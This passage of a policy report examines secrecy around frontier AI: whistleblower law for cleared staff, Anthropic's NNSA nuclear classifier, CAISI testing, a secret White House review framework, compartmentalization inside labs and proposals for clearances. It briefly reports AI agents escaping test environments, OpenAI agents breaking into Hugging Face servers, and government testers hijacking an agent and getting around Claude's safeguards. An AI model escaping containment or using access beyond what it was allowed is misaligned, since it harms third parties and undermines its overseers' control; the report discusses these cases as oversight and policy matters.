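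| California's attorney general | No | Possibly, for an unclassified report about catastrophic risk |
| A journalist | No | Generally not |

These laws don't clearly cover breaches of the restrictions that AI companies have negotiated. Suppose Maria finds that officials used Tarn's model to track Americans, which the contract forbids but the law allows. She can't report a crime because there wasn't one. She could argue that it was an abuse of authority, which the contractor law defines to include arbitrary conduct inconsistent with the successful performance of a contract. An inspector general might accept that, or might treat it as a commercial dispute for Tarn to settle. This uncertainty weakens any promise, such as OpenAI's, that cleared staff will help enforce limits on use.

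Legal protection may also not save her career. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have generally refused to review the merits of a decision to revoke a clearance. If she lost hers, an employer that can't lawfully dismiss her for reporting might still have no classified work to give her.

#### State law and the AI bills

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some whistleblowers at AI companies since January 2026. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and lets them report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. But a state can't authorize anyone to disclose federal secrets. The law also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a lawful but alarming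 military use of a model probably wouldn't count as one.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in 2025, would protect staff nationwide who report AI-related violations or security lapses to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their managers. It would help people like Jonas, Maria's uncleared colleague, who mostly know trade secrets. Maria could still share classified information only with someone authorized to receive it, because protection from dismissal would not give her permission to disclose it.

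### A nuclear test case

Companies face the same difficulty when they want to publish safety research that depends on government secrets. Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, is probably the best documented example.

NNSA began testing whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon in 2024. It later gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators meant to separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. An Anthropic official told *Wired* that the list is "controlled but not classified", which meant uncleared engineers could use it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, tested it on hundreds of invented conversations rather than real customer ones, and added it to the monitoring of Claude.

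Anthropic described the project in August 2025. The classifier detected 94.8 percent of the harmful test conversations and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of about 96 percent. In real use, it raised false alarms when events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and a further review of those conversations corrected these errors. It also caught members of Anthropic's testing team, who didn't know it was running.

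| Part of the work | What Anthropic published | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA's tests of Claude | That they took place, and their general purpose | Questions, scores and conclusions |
| Risk indicators | What they are meant to distinguish | The list |
| Classifier | General approach and headline accuracy | The full test set and enough detail to repeat the test |

The lack of false alarms in Anthropic's test is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The published numbers imply that about three-quarters of the test conversations were harmful, whereas nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent. If the test had used 300 conversations, about 75 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations would have almost an even chance of making no mistakes on those 75, yet in real use it would wrongly flag about 10,000 of every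 million harmless conversations.

Outsiders can't check whether the indicators cover the conversations that would help a bomb-maker, which is the more important question. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told *Wired* that a model without sensitive nuclear training data might do badly on NNSA's questions whether or not they were thorough. NNSA could answer her only by describing the questions. It has good reason not to, since a list of the most revealing questions about bomb design would itself help someone design one.

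Anthropic said it would share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Those companies could then copy it without the public seeing the list.

### Missing results

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, usually include pages of test scores, but their sections on nuclear risks can be almost empty. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it does not publish the results of NNSA's evaluations and that NNSA gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic's staff therefore had to judge a safeguard partly on NNSA's conclusions, without seeing the evidence for them.

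In its December 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI published results on nuclear and radiological questions but warned that it had used only unclassified information. It said a full assessment would require working with the Department of Energy. The published scores don't show how the model would do on the steps that matter most.

Companies also leave out details of biological tests by their own choice, not the government's, because they fear helping an attacker. They could reverse that choice without asking anyone.

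In 2025, government testing still produced public findings that other companies building agents could learn from. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes two flaws in OpenAI's agent that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped uncover. OpenAI's engineers had thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but by combining them with a known technique, the testers could take over another user's agent half the time. American and British government testers also found a way around Claude's safeguards so serious that Anthropic rebuilt the safeguards' whole architecture.

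CAISI, a small unit of the Commerce Department, also used to publish its own reports. It has published much less since the spring of 2026:

- In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early access to their models. That month the department took down a part of its website describing the agreements, without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.
- In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put a new executive order into effect, though it could keep testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this from The Wall Street Journal.
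- In November it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Some findings have still been published. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited that assessment in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, but complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Security seems an unlikely reason for withholding those findings, because anyone can test a Chinese model for censorship by asking it about Tiananmen Square.

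### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) moved the most sensitive testing toward the NSA. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

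They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. Government access can last up to 30 days before the partners receive the model. Many news reports described this as 30 days before public release, but the public might wait longer because the partners get the model first. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

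Government access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, insider risk and nondisclosure. These seem meant to protect the company's model from leaks by government testers. The order doesn't itself forbid a company from discussing its results. It also says it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing models.

Suppose Tarn submits its next model and the NSA rates it as covered. The agency can classify its test questions, results and threshold, since it produced them. If it does, Tarn can discuss the details only with cleared staff such as Maria. Jonas, who may have trained the part of the model that worries the agency, would have to fix a problem that nobody can fully describe to him. Tarn can still publish scores from its own hacking tests, as long as they don't draw on what the NSA told it.

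#### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the start of August but kept it private. They classified the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework itself. A White House official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to The Next Web. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft.

Only participating companies would see the details of the White House's AI framework, leaving other developers, researchers and even American allies to guess at them, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The participants included Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute. The meetings took place soon after several AI agents had escaped their test environments. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) described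 the White House and the companies as working on secret safety measures while lawmakers criticized an "ad-hoc" strategy.

More than two dozen organizations from the left and right signed a joint letter calling for the release of the White House AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Democrats in Congress were still asking for it in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

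*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to request government records. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The government then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

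According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a participating company may also share its model with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models and publishes some of its findings, so a limit on sharing might deprive the public of findings from a tester that the US government doesn't control.

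### Has the government secretly rejected models?

The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that officials were not blocking releases in May, when companies agreed to CAISI's reviews. VandeHei reported for Axios that by December the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and he compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He was unsure why officials kept it quiet.

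VandeHei had good access to officials and companies, but he gave no source for the claim, didn't name the models or their makers, and didn't explain what "rejected" meant. He also didn't say that all the models were unreleased, so the "several" might include two public cases. In June the government's export order led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later that month OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). If VandeHei was counting these cases, there may be few hidden rejections.

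The order gives no one the power to reject a model. Just Security argues that a compulsory permit system would require legislation, and that courts would quickly block one imposed without it. Officials might instead have persuaded a company to hold a model back, or threatened it with an export order like the one Anthropic received. A company that depends on government contracts may find it hard to refuse even a polite request.

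If people need official permission to publish, courts usually expect clear standards, quick decisions and a chance to appeal. A private request comes with none of these, and if a company quietly complies, no one else has a decision to challenge. A customer waiting for the model would see only a delay and might blame a technical problem. The pause in cryptography research worked in much the same way until reporters found out about it.

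### Contracts and redactions

The public also can't read most of the terms on which companies supply the military. MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* reported that the full texts of Google's and OpenAI's classified agreements with the Department of War had not been published by May 2026. OpenAI had released extracts from its agreement, but Google's customers and employees have to rely on summaries and leaks.

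A request under the Freedom of Information Act might not reveal much, because the government can withhold classified passages and confidential business information such as prices. Secrecy is harder to justify for the general terms on permitted uses. OpenAI published several clauses of its agreement within a day of signing, with no obvious harm to any operation.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to summarize their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. But a company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and its reasons, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

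That makes redactions visible, unlike a chapter left out of a system card. But a company can decide what national security requires without an official's agreement. The attorney general could challenge an abuse in court, though if the hidden passage contained NSA test results, the state's lawyers might have no right to read it.

### Which secrets are worth keeping?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. A good hacking test may reveal a technique that the NSA itself uses or a weakness in a real system. Companies might also train models on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which would raise scores without making the models more capable.

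Semafor argues against secrecy by pointing to other industries, where nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods. Its columnist still had some sympathy for the White House. He thought the government had little mature testing to hide, and that the framework's real use was to show officials early what models could do in attack and defense, information they would want to keep private anyway.

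That justifies secrecy about capabilities, but not about procedure. A foreign spy would learn little from knowing how long a review lasts, who sits on it or how a developer can object. Every participating company already knows the rules, so secrecy mostly hides them from smaller developers, researchers and voters. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A startup might not know whether its next model will need a review, while its largest rivals do.

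Whether to keep the threshold secret is harder to decide, because a developer that knew the exact threshold might tune its model to score just below it. Tech Policy Press argues that even a classified threshold should be only an initial screen, backed by tests for dangerous abilities, incident reports and checks for changes made after training. Officials could publish those other parts without revealing the threshold.

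The law firm McDermott warns in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* that the voluntary framework could become a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect. A company that stayed outside the framework could then be sued for failing to meet a standard it had never been allowed to read. Customers, such as a hospital choosing a model, would also have no way to tell whether the model had passed a review, failed one or never had one.

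Secrecy keeps scientists from correcting the tests, because they can't repeat an unpublished evaluation and find its errors. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican Senator Budd supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because open findings help later researchers. A proposal described in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would add independent assessment and published criteria for choosing trusted partners. Neither proposal requires the NSA to reveal any test questions.

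The government could also disclose more information after a delay. If it announced that it had just held back a powerful model, foreign spies might learn which company to target. Six months later, after the company has fixed the problem or released something stronger, the same announcement would do much less harm, and people could judge whether holding the model back had been worthwhile.

### Who can still check?

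Members of Congress can see classified information without a clearance because of their office, but their staff must be cleared, and agencies limit the most sensitive programs to certain committees. By law, the executive branch must keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities. Officials might argue that testing a company's model for hacking ability is cybersecurity work rather than an intelligence activity, in which case other committees might have to ask for the results.

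A member of Congress who learns that the NSA wrongly rejected a model normally can't tell voters. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, but their own chamber can punish them for revealing classified information. Members can hold closed hearings, cut an agency's budget or write a law. They would need advisers who understand both the model and the test for any of these, and few people with clearances have worked on frontier AI. The framework itself isn't classified, so officials could give it to any member who asks.

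The Department of War's inspector general can demand documents and interview officials, and could examine whether the NSA applied its threshold consistently or whether anyone used a review to punish a company in a contract dispute. But the Secretary may stop such an investigation to protect national security, and must then notify Congress. President Trump also dismissed the department's inspector general, along with more than a dozen others, in January 2025. Their successors may be just as thorough, but they know that they too could be dismissed quickly.

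Judges can read disputed records in private when someone sues under the Freedom of Information Act, so Protect Democracy may still get an independent decision on the documents it was refused. But courts rarely order the release of records that officials have properly classified.

Cleared employees may not know that they can challenge a classification they think is wrong. Executive Order 13526 gives this right to anyone with authorized access to the information, and it forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to prevent embarrassment. If Maria saw that the NSA had marked Tarn's poor score Secret only because the agency had approved the model anyway, she could file a challenge and appeal a refusal to an interagency panel. Jonas could not file one because he would never have seen the score.

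## How has research work changed inside the companies?

Most researchers at frontier AI companies probably never handle classified information, but many now work behind barriers that their employers built to protect company secrets. The public knows about most of these changes only from press reports:

| Company | Change | Date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Stricter review of papers, with delays of up to six months | Reported in April 2025 | Researchers learn early what they may publish |
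| OpenAI | Access limited by project, fingerprint scans, offline systems | Project limits by 2024; the rest reported in July 2025 | Protection from theft by Chinese rivals, according to people close to the company |
| OpenAI | Turnstiles, "tented spaces" and separate meeting areas | Reported in November 2026 | Protecting its technology, data and people |
| Meta | Closed building for its Superintelligence Lab | Reported in November 2026; the lab opened in June 2025 | None reported |
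| Anthropic | Strict staff vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk | Reported in November 2026 | Fake job applicants, and outside pressure on employees |

A press report shows only that a measure existed by that date, so some of these are probably older than they look.

### Tents and closed buildings

OpenAI limits access to research mainly through "information tenting". Employees may see a project's code and data, or discuss it, only after the company has "read them in". OpenAI used this method for its 2024 reasoning model, o1, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that the limits apply even to senior staff. OpenAI also took parts of its infrastructure off outside networks and set internal systems to block internet connections by default.

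"Read in" is a phrase from classified programs, and tenting works much like the need-to-know rule, but OpenAI decides who gets in and can change its mind at any time. If the fictional Tarn AI used tents, it could read Jonas, its German researcher, into its most secret commercial project within an afternoon and leave Maria out despite her clearance.

OpenAI's tenting system was clumsy at first. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. The company later got better at giving people access to the specific information they needed, but tenting still made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development.

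By November 2026 the company had physically separated its private and public meeting rooms and set different access rules for each area, according to the Financial Times report that Constantin summarized. This presumably makes it harder for a visitor to overhear a research meeting. The summary doesn't date the change, so it may have come before or after someone planted a listening device in an OpenAI conference room.

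Meta's barrier is simpler. Staff from the rest of the company can't enter the Menlo Park building that houses the Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The report doesn't mention clearances, and because the rule restricts Meta's own executives, it seems meant more to protect a commercial project than to comply with government rules.

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it monitors for insider risk. With such monitoring, a company can leave a researcher's access in place and look for unusual use of it, such as someone copying files they have never needed before. This interferes less with ordinary collaboration than a tent does, but it gives the company more reason to watch its employees.

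### Slower publication

Google began to hold back research well before its rivals were adding security measures such as turnstiles. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told researchers that the company would publish papers only after turning the work into products, the Washington Post reported that May.

Google DeepMind later tightened its publication rules further. Researchers told the Financial Times that managers had held some papers for up to six months and blocked others, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Six months is about four times the 30 working days that intelligence agencies are given to review a manuscript from someone with SCI access, though agencies can miss that deadline.

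The embargo reportedly applies to "strategic" papers on generative AI, and authors have to persuade several people that a paper deserves publication. According to the blogger Berkowitz's summary of the same report, DeepMind says that early decisions save researchers from wasting effort on papers they can't publish, and that it still publishes hundreds a year. One current researcher doubted that DeepMind would release the original paper on transformers today. Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and nearly all of today's language models, including those of Google's competitors, build on it.

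Some of the papers DeepMind held back showed Google's own models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. These papers contained no valuable method, and protection against spies can't explain why a company would hide an unflattering comparison of products that anyone can use.

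OpenAI's researchers also complained about limits on publishing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that researchers who tried to publish on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect", and that communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was considered appropriate to publish. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for such AI, gave publishing constraints as one reason for leaving in 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Lobbyists and press officers have little to do with classified work, so their involvement suggests that the company was concerned about its reputation and regulation, not only about competitors.

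### Rivals, spies or classified work?

Commercial rivalry, defense against espionage and classified obligations could each make a company more secretive, but they should do so at different times and in different places:

| Explanation | When secrecy should increase | Where it should increase |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial rivalry | After a competitor catches up or starts hiring staff away | Teams with new products or training methods, and papers that could help rivals or embarrass the company |
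| Defense against espionage | After a theft, an arrest or an official warning | Offices, networks and anyone who can reach model weights or valuable code |
| Classified obligations | When a company seeks a clearance or wins classified work | Cleared staff, their rooms, their networks and their writing |

Commercial rivalry best explains DeepMind's publication rules. The first limits came after ChatGPT's release and applied to papers that could help a competitor or make Google look bad. Obligations from classified work would instead have led to government review of papers by cleared staff.

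OpenAI's measures are harder to explain. In July 2025, Wilkins suggested several possible causes in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. OpenAI had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract about a month earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong rival model the previous winter, and Meta was offering some OpenAI researchers nine-figure bonuses to join it. But OpenAI was already using tents for o1 in 2024, so neither the Pentagon contract nor Meta's hiring spree can have started the practice.

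US authorities warned technology startups in 2024 that China and other adversaries were trying harder to get their data, according to the security site OODA Loop. A person close to OpenAI's security team said the DeepSeek episode then "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". This supports the espionage explanation imperfectly, because a fingerprint scanner doesn't prevent distillation, the kind of copying OpenAI suspected. The episode may have alarmed OpenAI about theft in general, or given it a good reason for measures it already wanted.

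The same precautions often protect against both commercial rivals and spies. A researcher who knows about only one project can reveal less to Meta or to a foreign agent. The two threats also overlap in DeepSeek, which is a commercial competitor from a rival state. Anthropic's concern with false identities is the clearest evidence of precautions aimed specifically at spies, because a competitor can usually hire a researcher openly.

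Classified obligations probably explain little of the company-wide change in research work, but they may matter a great deal to the small teams that do government work. Former intelligence officials could also bring habits such as "reading in" to a company's commercial projects. The best documented case of government influence on private research is the pause in cryptography work that the NSA requested in 2026. The pause affected only particular teams, and no known rule about classified information required it.

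### What the transparency scores can't separate

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measure of corporate openness about AI, scores developers on 100 questions about topics such as training data, computing power, testing and use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

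Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the 2025 edition had new and harder questions, and the share of companies that agreed to submit their own reports dropped from 74 to 30 percent. That edition also added four low-scoring companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49.

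The scores of individual companies give some evidence against classified work as the main cause:

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mistral | −37 |
| Meta | −29 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Google | −6 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Amazon | −2 |

Anthropic's and Amazon's scores barely moved, although Anthropic had models on classified American networks throughout this period and Amazon hosts those models for classified users. Mistral is a French company, and Meta was not among the four companies that won the Pentagon's large AI agreements in 2025. If classified work were driving the decline, the order of the companies should be quite different.

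That comparison is only suggestive. Six companies are too few for a statistical test, and Mistral lost some of its points in a year when it didn't prepare its own report. The index also measures what a company publishes about its flagship model, so a company could move half its researchers to a large classified project and keep the same score. Even a perfect company-wide measure of openness could obscure the effects of classified work, which would appear in particular teams.

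A newer audit, *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), avoids the problem of changing questions. It applied 24 of the index's 2025 questions, all about the first stage of training, to 41 downloadable models or groups of models. In 24 comparisons between successive releases from the same developer, disclosure fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven.

Meta's first Llama model came with a list of named data sources and the share of training data from each, but later Llama reports gave only broader categories. DeepSeek's score in the audit dropped from 6 to 3 over its last few releases. American security clearances can't explain a decline at a Chinese company. But the audit doesn't cover the closed models that matter most here, such as Claude and OpenAI's flagship models.

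*The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, despite its classified work, came first in five of the six areas of the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 safety index. The reviewers still criticized its "questionable military engagements". A company can be relatively open about its safety policies and public models while the public, and sometimes its own chief executive, knows little about what the military does with those models.

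### Letters and resignations

Employees have protested both secrecy and military contracts, and the two kinds of protest are easy to confuse. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that in June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter stating that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. The agreements were with their employers, not with the government.

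The larger protests of early 2026 were about how the military would use AI. Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies not to let the government use their models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a court brief in March supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. They signed in a personal capacity, and they included Dean, who had told Google's researchers three years earlier to publish less.

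The letter can't show what most AI researchers thought. Nine hundred signatures is a lot for a letter criticizing the signers' own employers, but Google alone has well over 100,000 employees, most of whom don't work on AI. The letter also doesn't show that AI researchers objected to clearances or locked rooms.

Nolan also reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, quit in protest at the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She objected partly to the process, because OpenAI had reached the agreement so quickly that employees had little time to argue about it.

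Employee protest seems to achieve less than it once did. In 2018, employee objections helped persuade Google not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the military. In 2026, Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon despite the letter. By August, it had had what Fortune (2026) called a "very public fight" with DeepMind staff over defense contracts.

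The most sought-after researchers still have considerable power. Companies compete for them with pay of up to hundreds of millions of dollars and often let them speak freely about their work and their competitors, according to an Axios report summarized in International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). Some publicly criticize their own employers. Secrecy at these companies is therefore uneven, and people with less bargaining power may reasonably be more careful about what they say.

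### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organization. A spokesperson said the researchers had broken its policies on "sensitive company information" and gone outside established procedures (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). OpenAI also said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct.

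The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, then published their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

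Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced models open to monitoring. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He believes OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and circulated an internal memo and a public statement.

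The public accounts all concern company secrets. OpenAI referred to company information and company policies, and the coverage of the dispute doesn't mention classified material or clearances. A leak of classified information would also have been a matter for the government, whereas OpenAI could investigate and punish a breach of company rules on its own.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorized. Both accounts could be partly true, since Korbak might have had permission to talk to METR and still shared something that OpenAI's procedures barred. About three weeks before the dismissals became public, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI that new reporting suggested the company may have limited an independent audit of the incident. That makes the researchers' suspicion easier to understand, but METR published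 a detailed report in late August.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he was fired for sharing a safety document with outside researchers. He had earlier written a memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to protect its model weights from Chinese espionage, and he says he received a formal warning for sending it to the board, according to *OpenAI #8* by the blogger TheZvi. If his account is accurate, OpenAI punished him for raising a threat that it later spent heavily to guard against.

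The three researchers dismissed in 2026 feared that OpenAI's messages about their case had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, a vague explanation could have that effect. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator could lead to dismissal, and may avoid them all.

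### What happens when colleagues can't compare notes?

Some of the best firsthand evidence on compartmentalization comes from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described how young soldiers ran bomb calculations on punch-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They took nine months to solve three problems. After security officials let Feynman tell them the purpose, they invented better methods, worked nights and solved nine problems in three months.

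That is roughly a ninefold increase in speed, though the explanation wasn't the only cause. Feynman had also taken charge of the group, and the soldiers had learned to run several problems at once. He was also retelling a favorite story three decades later, so his account may not be exact. Still, it illustrates a real drawback of secrecy, because people who don't know what their work is for have trouble seeing how to improve it.

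Feynman's other story is about safety. Because secrecy had separated them from the physicists, workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were handling large tanks of uranium solution without knowing how a chain reaction worked. Army officers there knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed smaller amounts were safe. They didn't know that water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount in solution can start a dangerous reaction. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed the problem, and Feynman then went to explain the physics to the plant's staff.

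AI companies could have the same trouble with less visible hazards. Suppose ten of Tarn's 100 researchers work daily on training code that contains a subtle flaw. Each of them has a 5 percent chance of spotting it, and each of the other 90 has a 1 percent chance. If everyone can see the code, the chance that at least one person finds the flaw is 1 − (0.95¹⁰ × 0.99⁹⁰), or about 76 percent. If Tarn puts the code in a tent with only the ten, the chance falls to about 40 percent.

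The same arithmetic applies to leaks. If each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the code in a given year, the tent cuts Tarn's yearly risk of a leak from about 10 percent to 1 percent. These numbers are invented, and real people's chances aren't independent, but the example shows why a tent can be sensible for a file whose leak would be disastrous and a bad idea for code whose worst danger is an unnoticed mistake.

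Research on innovation finds both benefits and drawbacks to secrecy. The economist Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 patent applications that the US government made secret during World War II. The secrecy orders kept the inventions out of public view, but they reduced and delayed later inventions that built on them. In an experiment by Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani, programmers who could see each other's solutions to a biology problem improved existing approaches efficiently but explored a narrower range of ideas. Separate teams at an AI company might therefore duplicate each other's failures but occasionally find something that one big team would have missed.

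Neither study tested safety work, which may depend more than most research on access to several projects. A researcher checking whether a worrying behavior is spreading has to compare several models, some of them unreleased and built by different teams. Tarn could give a few safety reviewers access to every tent, but they would then know more of its secrets than almost anyone else, and spies would most want to recruit them.

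## Would clearances for all frontier researchers make AI safer?

Requiring every frontier researcher to hold a government clearance would probably prevent some theft, but it would also shut out many of the people who build the models and do little about most of the security failures AI companies have had so far. Strict vetting for the few people who could do the most damage, combined with technical limits on what anyone can copy, seems like a better tradeoff. This is a judgment, since no frontier company is known to have tried a universal requirement.

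### The proposals

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for requiring clearances for all research staff. OpenAI had fired him that April over an alleged leak. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he argued that AI companies were protecting the country's most important defense secrets about as well as an ordinary startup protects its software. He wanted all research staff to work in SCIFs, hold clearances, and accept constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". He thought companies could not do this alone, because only the government can vet people so intensively and threaten them with prison for leaking.

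Another chapter, *IV. The Project*, predicts that a core team of a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site by 2028 at the latest. Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast. It need not mean nationalization, since the companies might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Daily life there would be restrictive. SCIFs can ban even fitness trackers, and an AI project would probably need tighter security than most of them have, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*

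RAND, a research organization that often works for the government, published a report the same year that grades security by the attacker a system can withstand. It has five levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap* quotes the definitions of the top three:

- Security Level 3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and insider threats.
- Security Level 4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading "cyber-capable institutions", such as the intelligence agencies of major powers.
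- Security Level 5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the very best of them.

The same article puts the frontier companies at roughly Level 3. These definitions describe systems, not employees, and don't mention clearances. Nevo, who helped write the RAND report, lists personnel security in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* as one of several things a national program would need to reach the top level, alongside hardware and software security.

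The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025, has turned the top security level into a draft standard. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though that doesn't mean they endorse it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is designed for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It sorts employees into five "sensitivity levels". People at the lowest level get baseline checks, while those at the top two levels and their references go through verified interviews. The draft calls the top sensitivity level a "clearance", but the company grants it.

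These levels are less selective than they look, because people could access the protected network only from hardened areas called Red Zones, and only those with the top level could enter one without an escort. Anyone who worked on a protected model every day would therefore need the top level or a constant escort. How many people this affected would depend on how many models the company chose to protect.

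| Proposal | Who gets the strictest vetting | Who does the vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | All research staff at the frontier | The government |
| RAND's Security Level 5 | The definition doesn't specify | The definition doesn't specify |
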